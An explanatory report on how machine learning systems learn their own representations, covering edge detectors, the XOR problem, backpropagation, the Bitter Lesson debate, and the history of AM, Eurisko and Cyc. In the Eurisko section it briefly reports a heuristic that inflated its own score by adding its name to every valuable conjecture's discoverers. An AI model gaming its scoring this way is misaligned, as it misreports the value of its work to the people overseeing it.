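# Machines that learn their own representations, and whether they could speed up AI progress

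## What it means for a machine to learn its own representations

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values and a sentence as a string of character codes, and it is hard to tell from these whether the photograph shows a dog or the sentence is a complaint. A program therefore needs a more useful description of its input. The description it computes with is called its representation. For decades, people mostly designed representations by hand, task by task. Representation learning is the study of programs that learn them through training. Some researchers think that general intelligence (the ability to learn and perform well across most tasks that people can do) will come only from such programs.

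A representation is usually a list of numbers called features. For example, a feature might be 1 if a picture has a vertical edge at a certain spot and 0 if it doesn't. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats David Marr's definition of a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit. A photograph's brightness values determine where every edge is, but a program has to compute those locations unless the representation includes edge features.

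*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) shows with a counting argument that lists of features are also compact. Ten on/off features can distinguish up to 2^10 = 1,024 inputs, while a scheme with a separate slot for every kind of input would need 1,024 slots. Much of the effort in applied machine learning at the time went into feature engineering, in which experts write the features themselves. According to the review, experts had to do this work because the learning algorithms could not extract the useful information on their own.

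### An edge detector by hand and by training

Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented a well-known edge detector at Stanford in 1968. Its core is a grid of nine numbers, which Girod (2013), in *Edge Detection*, gives as:

```
−1  0  1
−2  0  2
−1  0  1
```

A program lays this grid over a 3×3 patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. If the patch has brightness 10 in its left and middle columns and 200 in its right column, the sum is −10 − 20 − 10 + 200 + 400 + 200 = 760, a strong response. On an evenly lit patch, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. They also cancel when the edge is horizontal, so the full detector also applies the same grid turned 90 degrees and combines the two sums.

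A person chose all nine numbers using what they knew about edges, and that knowledge is enough only for fairly simple images. In the University of Edinburgh's image-processing tutorial *Sobel Edge Detector*, a cut-off of 150 picks out every edge of a smooth object in a clean image. When random noise is added to the same image, no cut-off removes all the noise while keeping the edges.

Training can set such numbers instead. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts with an even simpler detector, the pair [1, −1], which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On a 6×8 test image with a dark band down the middle, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. The textbook then replaces the pair with two random numbers and lets a training procedure adjust them to reproduce the detector's outputs. After ten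 adjustments, the numbers are about 1.04 and −0.93. The example demonstrates the procedure well, but it is a weak demonstration of discovery because the target outputs came from a detector that somebody had already designed.

InceptionV1, an image classifier, learned to detect edges although its training photographs, from the ImageNet collection, were labelled only with what they show. It is a neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers by what they respond to. The first layer consists mostly of detectors for edges and colour contrast. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to lines, and others respond to small curves and corners.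 By the fifth layer, some units respond to the boundaries between objects. Training produced the edge detectors because their outputs were useful to later layers.

Any engineer would have listed some of these features, but probably not others. One family of units responds to boundaries between fine and coarse detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts these units with the curve detectors, which were unsurprising. Other units detect the way fur parts, and Olah and colleagues attribute them to the number of dogs in ImageNet. The network would presumably have learned different features from different photographs.

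The family names are human interpretations of what the units do, and Olah and colleagues describe some of them as categories of convenience. Some learned features also don't correspond to a single unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve detectors that appear only as a pattern across many units, so inspecting units one at a time misses them. Defining a feature as "one element of the list" is therefore slightly idealised, though it works for most purposes.

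### A worked example: exactly one of two

The "exclusive or" (XOR) function shows why features matter so much. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's *The XOR Problem*, it is the simplest function of binary inputs that a single-layer network cannot compute.

A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Drawn on paper, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with a straight line. XOR makes four demands on it:

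- Input (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Input (1,0) must give 1, so w1 > t.
- Input (0,1) must give 1, so w2 > t.
- Input (1,1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

If w1 > t and w2 > t, then w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the requirement for (1,1), so no choice of weights works. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams attribute this to similarity. A network without intermediate units maps similar inputs to similar outputs, but here the inputs with least in common, (0,0) and (1,1), need the same output.

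A person who sees the difficulty can remove it by adding one feature, the product x1·x2, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. A single unit is then enough: step(x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 − 0.5), where step(z) is 1 when z is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

A network can solve the problem from the raw inputs if it has two hidden units, that is, units between input and output:

h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
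output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

The unit h1 comes on when at least one input is on, and h2 when both are. All four cases come out right by either route:

| x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 − 0.5 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

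The columns for h2 and x1·x2 are identical, so the hidden unit computes the engineer's feature. In the new description, (h1, h2), the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1,0), which a straight line can separate from (0,0) and (1,1). The hidden layer has re-described the inputs so that an easy method works on a problem where it used to fail.

So far, though, a person has chosen every weight in this network, so its features are as hand-built as the product. They become learned only when training sets the weights.

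### How training finds the weights

The usual method is gradient descent. It needs a measure of how wrong the network is, typically the squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones, added up over the examples. Call this error E. For each weight, the method works out whether a slight increase would make E rise or fall, and how steeply, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers E. Then it repeats. In symbols, each weight w changes by the rule

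w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and receives an input of 2 for which the correct output is 6. The network outputs 1 × 2 = 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight becomes 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the output 5.2 and the error 0.64. Another step takes the weight to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. With η = 0.3, the first step would have overshot to 5.8 and raised the error to about 31, which is why people tune the learning rate with some care.

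The step function doesn't work in this procedure. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the step function with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also had to find the slopes for weights that feed hidden units, which have no specified correct output. To do this they used backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers.

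They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. One run used a network with a single hidden unit and direct connections from input to output. After 558 passes through the four cases, the hidden unit had learned to come on when neither input is on, which is roughly a mirror image of the feature a person would add and works equally well. Only two runs failed, and both got stuck at a point where every small change made the error worse, with an output of 0.5 for two of the four cases.

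The other problems Rumelhart and colleagues tried are better evidence that training can find representations its designers did not have in mind. One was parity, which extends XOR to longer inputs: the output should be 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. With four inputs and four hidden units, training turned the hidden units into a counter, with as many of them on as there were inputs off. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution beforehand. In another test, the network had to pass eight different patterns through three hidden units and reproduce them as output. The textbook solution is to number the patterns in binary, but training produced a code that used half-values as well as 0 and 1. These are toy problems, and Rumelhart and colleagues supplied the correct output for every case.

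### Where the target comes from

The correct output that training compares against is the target, and the three main kinds of learning differ in what they use for one.

In supervised learning, the target is an answer that comes with each example, usually from a person. The labels on ImageNet photographs and the four correct outputs of XOR are targets.

Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the data. For example, a model can be trained to predict the next word of a sentence or a hidden part of a video. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this as a function G that splits a raw sample x into an input and a target, (x_in, x_tar) = G(x). Training then proceeds as in the supervised case. The data doesn't need to be labeled by hand, but someone still has to choose G. Dupoux and colleagues point out that this choice typically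 takes considerable expertise and differs from one domain to the next.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward rather than a correct answer, and adjusts itself so that rewarding actions become more likely. It tries to maximize the expected total reward, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a win worth 1 after ten steps counts for about 0.35 at the outset, so quick wins are worth more than slow ones. In self-play, a variant common in board games, the system plays against copies of itself. Some reinforcement learning systems also train a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state and an action.

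### What people still supply

The phrase "self-learning system" usually means one that improves from data or experience without people supplying its features or the right answers. Such a system still depends on people for much else. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes machine learning as representation plus objective plus optimization. Counting the data and the targets separately gives five things that people may supply: the features, the targets, the data, the objective (the quantity that training makes smaller or larger) and the learning procedure. Systems differ in how many of the five come from people.

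| System | Features | Targets | Data | Objective | Learning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel edge detector | people | none | none | none | none |
| Single unit for XOR, given x1·x2 and then trained | people | people | people | people | people |
| XOR network with trained hidden units | training | people | people | people | people |
| InceptionV1 | training | people, as labels | people, as photographs | people | people |
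| Next-word predictor | training | the text itself | people, who wrote and selected the text | people | people |
| Self-play game program | training | none; the rules yield a reward | the program's own games | people | people |

InceptionV1 learned its features but depended on people for the other four items. A next-word predictor needs no labels, but people wrote every sentence it trains on. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) orders methods along a similar scale, from programs that search with hand-made rules of thumb, to programs that learn features from examples, to self-play programs that also generate the examples. Even with self-play, people wrote the rules of the game, set winning as the aim and designed the training.

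In their critique of current AI, Dupoux and colleagues write that learning is "outsourced" to human experts, who collect and curate the data for each stage of training, engineer a separate objective or reward for it, and fix the order of the stages by trial and error. Once in use, the model learns essentially nothing. They advocate a different design, so they have a reason to stress the contrast, but their list of human contributions agrees with the table. A claim that a system "taught itself" may cover one of the five items or several, so this report describes all five for each of the eight cases below.

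Some of what people supply is easy to overlook because it is in the network's design, which here counts as part of the learning procedure. Every design makes some things easier to learn than others before any data arrive, and this is called its inductive bias. Training D2L's edge detector meant finding only two numbers, because its designers had decided to slide one small detector across the whole picture. A layer that connected each of the 48 pixels to each of the 42 outputs would have had 2,016. Adam Mickiewicz University's *The Convolution Operation* lists the assumptions behind this design: nearby pixels belong together, the same detector is useful everywhere, and shifting the picture should shift the features by the same amount.

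Bengio and colleagues favoured assumptions like these if they were generic. Their list includes smoothness (similar inputs usually call for similar outputs), hierarchy (abstract concepts build on simpler ones) and sparsity (only a few of the possible features matter for any one input). They wanted designers to build in general facts about the world and leave facts about a particular task to training. The border between the two is blurry. A sliding detector suits any photograph, but it would be a poor choice for a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, where neighbouring columns have no special connection. The detector therefore already contains some human knowledge about pictures.

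## The argument that general intelligence needs learned representations

Even a system that learns contains some human knowledge, so the dispute is over how much people should put in. Researchers who want to put in as little as possible usually argue from cost:

1. The world holds more than people can write down.
2. Hand-engineered knowledge grows with human labour, while learned knowledge grows with computation.
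3. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and human labour doesn't.
4. Systems that learn will therefore overtake systems that depend on hand-engineered knowledge.
5. General intelligence has to cope with most of the world, so it will come only from systems that learn, and they must learn their representations too.

The word "only" makes the conclusion stronger than the earlier steps support. Steps 2 to 4 are predictions about which approach will need fewer resources in the long run, but an approach that needs more may still work. The argument rules out that approach only if step 1 is true in the strong sense that writing everything down is impossible, not just slow.

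### Could people write enough down?

Turing (1950) thought that programming a computer by hand to pass for a person in typed conversation would be slow but possible. He would have been surprised if the program needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes. He wrote roughly 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits, which is enough if they discard nothing.

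Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult's mind, so he proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank pages. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. He also described the alternative, a machine with a complete system of logic built in, and did not rule it out.

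The people who built expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, soon found that writing down this knowledge was slow. One of the first such systems, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules. In its earliest version, according to its builders' account in *Knowledge Engineering*, the atomic weight of carbon was written into a function called WEIGHT, which returned 12 when given the letter C. Each new element or isotope meant rewriting the function. A table of weights would have avoided the rewriting, but someone would still have had to fill it in. The builders were already calling this work a bottleneck in 1970, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, made "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" a standard phrase.

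Feigenbaum (1993), in *Tiger in a Cage*, claimed that expert systems often performed at a world-class level, but only in narrow areas. This is consistent with step 1 but doesn't prove it, because a larger effort might have achieved breadth. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 expecting that it would.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) makes the stronger claim required for step 5. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents. His view is plausible for recognising a dog, which people do easily without being able to say how, but clearly false for some other tasks. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as a non-expert outsider to the debate, points out that nobody uses deep learning (training networks with many layers)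 to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. People understand those well enough to program them directly.

Step 1 is also a problem for systems that learn once and then stop. If the world is too big to write down, it is probably also too big to capture in data collected in advance. Dupoux and colleagues note that real life always produces cases missing from the training data, and that it keeps changing, so a larger training set doesn't solve the problem.

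### When learning overtakes

Steps 2 to 4 are the core of *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers work as if the amount of computation were fixed. Within one project it nearly is, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. By then the added knowledge has stopped helping and may get in the way, because it makes programs more complicated and harder to scale. The methods that benefit from more computation are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

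How soon the crossover comes depends on numbers that Sutton doesn't give. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team enters 100,000 facts a year, a learning system starts at 1,000 a year, and the available computation doubles every two years. If the system's learning rate is proportional to computation, it needs a hundredfold increase to match the team's rate, which takes about 13 years. If the rate grows with the square root of computation, the system needs a ten-thousandfold increase, which takes about 27 years. If each doubling adds only 1,000 facts a year to the rate, the system needs 99 doublings, or 198 years. All three cases satisfy the premises, but only the first two matter much to anyone planning research. Nielsen makes the same complaint about Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred.

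Sutton draws his evidence from the history of speech recognition, computer vision, chess and Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that relied on more computation. In computer vision, deep networks have replaced methods that searched images for edges and other hand-designed features. Sutton chose these four fields because they illustrate the lesson, so they can't show how often it holds.

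Chess is also a less clear example than Sutton suggests. He credits massive search for the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Nielsen agrees that search mattered, since the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak. But it scored each position using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert chess knowledge. For example, a rook is normally worth less when a pawn blocks its file (its column of the board), but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Other features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost.

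Deep Blue therefore supports Sutton's point about computation but not the case for learned representations, because people designed its features. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, is better evidence because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, without hand-engineered features. Nielsen takes it as support for Sutton, but he guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, the people who put chess knowledge into Deep Blue made the right choice at the time.

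More computation doesn't always win, even now. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program with an excellent search and a human-designed method of judging positions. Its developers kept the search but replaced that method with a trained network hundreds of times smaller than the largest one used by Leela, a rival that had learned by playing at enormous scale. Stockfish then overtook Leela. The post presents this as a limit on Sutton's lesson, and it is one if the lesson is that the larger computation wins. But the example still supports learned representations, because the network replaced a hand-written method.

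### Why the features have to be learned

A system can learn and still depend on features designed by people, as the single XOR unit did once a person had added x1·x2. Step 5 therefore needs a reason why learning from such features isn't enough for general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first networks for reading handwriting, argued for learned representations in his lectures. LeCun (2009) asked how little prior knowledge a designer needs to build in. He ruled out template matching, which compares an input with stored examples, and "shallow" learning, which only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features. He called these methods useful but inefficient, because most complex functions are easier to build from several layers.

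The parity problem, which is to decide whether an odd number of inputs are on, shows how large the difference can be. With 20 on/off inputs, 2^19 = 524,288 patterns have an odd number on. A template matcher has to store every one of them, because changing any single input changes the answer, so it can't rely on similarity between patterns. A network that counts its active inputs needs only 20 hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network that learned this kind of solution for four inputs. Parity is an extreme case, though, and templates work much better on the many practical problems where similar inputs call for similar outputs.

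At the time, researchers didn't know whether training could find good features for harder problems, and two of the leading advocates of learned representations were relying on methods that mostly didn't exist yet. Bengio (2007) told a summer school that no algorithm could yet discover high-level abstractions. In *EndtoEnd Learning*, LeCun (2008) predicted that learning would become better than human engineers at designing features for vision, and said that this had already happened in handwriting recognition.

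### From human features to human data

By 2025 the argument had shifted from features to training data. Large language models learn their own features, but from text that people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Sutton see this reliance on human data as the next bottleneck. They argue that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science will soon run out, and that it can't contain theorems and technologies nobody has discovered yet. They propose that systems generate their own data by acting and observing the results, so that the data improves as the systems do.

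Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to generate another hundred million by interacting with a proof system. The example is strong because proofs can be checked automatically and exactly. However, AlphaProof still began with human proofs, and mathematics is unusual in having a perfect checker.

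For other domains, Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which depend on what an action leads to in the world. If an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it, the assistant can't learn anything the expert fails to appreciate. Basing the reward on the user's sleep and resting heart rate removes that limit. The user would still choose the goal. A separate network would translate that goal into a combination of measurements and adjust the combination when the user was unhappy with the results, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

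*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Sutton's four fields all have objectives that are easy to state and measure, such as winning a game or matching a transcript. Most organisations can't define their objectives that clearly, and people learn to game the measures they do adopt. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that human text gave AI its breadth. They expect AI that learns from experience to keep that breadth and also make discoveries, but they have no results for the health assistant they propose.

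Turing had already noted another limit, that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments gets no more information than the number of signals. Suppose the pupil must learn a text of 1,000 characters drawn at random from 26 letters and a space. Each character carries log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits, so a pupil who learns only from yes-or-no answers needs about 4,750 of them. Turing concluded that the teacher should also use language. Machines can make up for some of this limit with a huge number of trials, as AlphaProof did. Silver and Sutton also want systems to learn world models, and a system that predicts everything that happens next has much more information to learn from than a single reward provides.

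### What people still build in

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the winning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in a different place. The image classifiers that Sutton admires are convolutional networks, which use sliding detectors because people decided in advance that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks says that making a network learn this too would multiply the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

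Brooks thinks these networks need more built-in knowledge. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red under different kinds of light. People could teach a network the same thing by collecting and labelling enough photographs, but Brooks counts this as another way of building the knowledge in. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without people.

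Sutton had already granted part of this when he wrote that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, though he objected to building in much more. The remaining disagreement is about how to count the labour. An hour of human work on convolution, which helps with nearly any photograph, is much more widely useful than an hour on a rule about rooks, which helps only with chess. Brooks also complained that most problems needed their own specially designed network. That was fair in 2019, but it is less so now that one general design, the transformer, underlies most language models and many image systems. His point about data sets has held up better, and Dupoux and colleagues were still making a version of it in 2026.

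Brooks also disputes step 3, citing computer architects who say that the doubling time for computation on a single chip is stretching from one year to twenty. If each doubling takes twenty years, even the fastest crossover in the invented example above would take about 130 years. Computers also use more power than brains. A self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, and a human brain uses about 20. Nielsen expects the trend to slow too, but guesses that specialised chips and stacked circuits could still improve computation per unit of cost a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, over the next few decades. Both forecasts are rough guesses, but Brooks is right that we should compare total costs, including data, energy and designers.

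People have to give a learning system at least some built-in assumptions, because examples alone don't determine the outputs it hasn't seen. For example, three on/off inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions from them to a single on/off output. If a system has seen the correct output for six combinations, four functions still fit, because the two remaining outputs could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. For each unseen combination, two of these functions give 1 and two give 0, so any guess is right exactly half the time when averaged over all four. The system can beat chance only if it has an inductive bias, meaning that it treats some functions as more likely than others, and the six examples give it no grounds for doing so. Results of this kind are known as "no free lunch" theorems, and they imply that the notebook in Turing's analogy can't be completely blank.

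Advocates of learning accepted this long ago. Bengio and LeCun discussed it in their 2007 chapter on scaling learning algorithms towards AI. According to *The AI set of functions*, a 2010 blog post that summarises their answer, no algorithm can work for all possible functions, but it only has to work for the "AI set", the functions that matter for intelligent behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out learning without bias, but leaves open whether the bias should be general or detailed.

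The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a good deal of detail built in. In a 2018 paper on AlphaZero, he argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate, since its programmers had built in a tree search. He suggested giving systems innate representations of things like objects and causes, a list that closely resembles what Sutton says to leave out. Animal brains have a great deal of structure at birth, which offers some support for Marcus. But that structure came from evolution, which is itself a kind of search, so it isn't evidence that people have to design it.

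A more practical argument for Marcus's side comes from physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory (simulating particle physics on a grid) but works once designers enforce the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems about right, and most of what people mean by common sense is knowledge of that kind. Rezende's point also weakens step 5, because a generally intelligent system might learn most of its representations and still have a few exact ones that people wrote.

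### Three claims about speed

People who argue for learned representations often also claim that they would speed up AI progress. That claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The **bottleneck claim** is that learning gives a one-time gain by removing a human task. Bengio and colleagues wrote that less feature engineering would let people build new applications faster. Suppose a field's test scores rise by 2 points a year while experts write the features. When training takes over, scores might jump by 10 points and then go back to rising by 2 a year. A test of the claim would compare the labour needed for a new task before and after the switch, and look for a jump in results. The labour count has to include labelling, data collection and network design, because Brooks says human work has moved there.

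Sutton's **scaling claim** is that learning turns more computation into more ability. If each doubling of computation adds 3 points to a test score, the score rises by 3 points a year when computation doubles every year, but by only 0.15 points a year when doubling takes twenty years. The best evidence for the claim would come from training the same method with different amounts of computation and comparing it with a hand-engineered method given the same amounts. Comparing an old system with a new one is much weaker evidence, because the new one usually has better algorithms as well as more computation.

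The **feedback claim** is that learning systems improve the next learning systems, so the rate of progress increases, perhaps from 2 points a year to 3 and then to 4.5. Neither of the other claims implies this. In Turing's plan, a person improves the child machine, so the cycle runs at the speed of a human experimenter. Evidence for feedback would first have to show that a machine found a better learning method, and that the method works on tasks it wasn't developed for. It would then have to show that the improved system found the next improvement sooner, with computation and the number of human researchers held constant, because more chips or more staff could also speed up progress.

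Silver and Sutton expect agents that run their own experiments to speed up science, but they also mention a "natural brake" on self-improvement. A new drug still needs slow trials in people, however clever its designer. The brake is much weaker for board games and formal proofs, where every trial happens inside a computer.

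## Cyc: forty years of entering knowledge by hand

Before Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense by hand, he tried to build a program that improved its own way of learning. He gave up because of his experiments' results, so his case for entering knowledge by hand deserves a close look.

### AM and Eurisko

AM, the program described in Lenat's 1976 PhD thesis, searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. Lenat supplied 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for inventing concepts, finding examples of them and scoring how interesting they were. AM kept a list of tasks and worked on whichever had the highest score. Under a typical heuristic, if a test rarely came out true, AM tried a more general version. Two sets are rarely equal, so AM might loosen "these sets are equal" to "these sets have the same length", a step towards the idea of number. It might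 also produce "these sets have the same first element", which isn't useful.

AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Lenat followed the runs and gave concepts their familiar names when he recognised them. The hard part of such a search is choosing what to keep, which AM did using Lenat's heuristics. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a program can easily generate endless true theorems, but that it isn't clear what makes some of them interesting to mathematicians.

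Eventually AM ran out of good tasks and went back to elementary arithmetic. *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's (2025) history of Lenat's projects, attributes this to AM's fixed set of heuristics. Each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. With D discoveries and H heuristics, 24 × D = 24 × H, so D = H. AM had 250 heuristics and couldn't invent more, so it was limited to about 250 discoveries.

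In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) blamed this inability and traced it to representation. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the program for a mathematical function often gives another meaningful function, but small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always gave a useless rule. Lenat and Brown also admitted that the code for apparently simple notions such as "not often" and "similar to" contained a lot of knowledge about mathematics, so people had supplied more knowledge than is apparent from the list of heuristics.

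Lenat's next program, Eurisko, used a language designed for heuristics, so that it could modify them too. In 1981 it won a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles in which players design fleets within a budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. It won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat took about 60% of the credit for himself, because he had removed bad heuristics each morning and added others. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar fleet, so people could find the game's weaknesses too.

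Eurisko created new heuristics and applied some of them to more than one task. One reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable conjecture. But the heuristics for making heuristics also stopped being productive, so the feedback weakened instead of accelerating. Nobody knew quite why. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called AM a success as behaviour but a failure as method, because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that the automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise had never appeared.

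### Why Lenat put knowledge before learning

In the 1983 version of their paper, Lenat and Brown wrote that devising suitable representations was as serious a bottleneck as entering knowledge, which is close to the argument for learned representations. Lenat had a different diagnosis by 1987, when he and Feigenbaum wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which they later expanded into a 1991 journal article. They wrote that they had hoped Eurisko's limit would be the need to learn new representations, but had concluded that it was a lack of ordinary knowledge about the world.

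Lenat and Feigenbaum's main evidence that knowledge matters more than clever reasoning was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14.7 million, and further rules from chemistry and mass spectrometry cut it to 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that 43 million processors might give the same speed-up, but that in 1965 researchers could get the rules by asking a chemist.

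Sutton thinks researchers who rely on asking an expert, such as the chemist, are making a mistake in the long run. But even Lenat and Feigenbaum thought enough raw computing speed could achieve fixed goals, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time. Chess and speech are two of Sutton's four examples, so the two sides disagree less about them than one might expect.

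Outside its speciality, an expert system could make absurd mistakes. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on general knowledge or on analogies with something they know. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that learning needed the same support. A program can only interpret a new fact by relating it to facts it already has, so it learns slowly when it has few. They proposed that people enter a large "seed" of knowledge by hand. The system would then learn faster by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge it would do its own research.

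Cyc's designers expected the hand-entered seed of knowledge to need under a million frames (a frame is a concept together with its properties). They got one estimate, 900,000, by assuming 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, and another, 800,000, by assuming four new memories an hour for the 200,000 hours between birth and age 21. They budgeted about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

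The plan depended on how much existing knowledge speeds up learning, which nobody had measured. Suppose people enter h facts a year, and the system learns c new facts a year for each fact they have entered. After T years, people have entered hT facts, so the system learns chT facts a year. This matches the human rate when T = 1/c. If c is 0.1, learning catches up after ten years, but if c is 0.01, it takes a hundred. In this simple model, hiring more people doesn't bring the date forward, because it raises both rates by the same factor.

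### An everyday fact in Cyc's logic

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. The project's staff first used frames, but these were awkward for statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". By the late 1980s they had switched to a formal logic called CycL. The project became a company, Cycorp, in 1995.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? One of the facts needed is that people love their children:

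```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

This reads: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y. Call the person p and the daughter d. The argument then runs as follows:

- A daughter is one of a person's children, so p is a parent of d.
- People love their children, so p loves d.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so p knows that d has walked.
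- A first step is a significant accomplishment, and d has never walked before, so d has accomplished something significant.
- Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy, so p is happy.
- Happy people smile, so p is smiling.

The actual procedure uses the same rules, but it assumes that p is not smiling and combines the facts until it reaches a contradiction. If a user asks why p is smiling, the chain of steps is the answer.

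Each rule is only usually true, and errors add up. If each of the six rules independently held 95% of the time, all six would hold about 74% of the time (0.95^6). Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold about 37% of the time. Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer, rather than multiplying probabilities like this, and usually prefers the more specific arguments. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in one town speak Basque, Cyc uses the rule about the town for people who live there.

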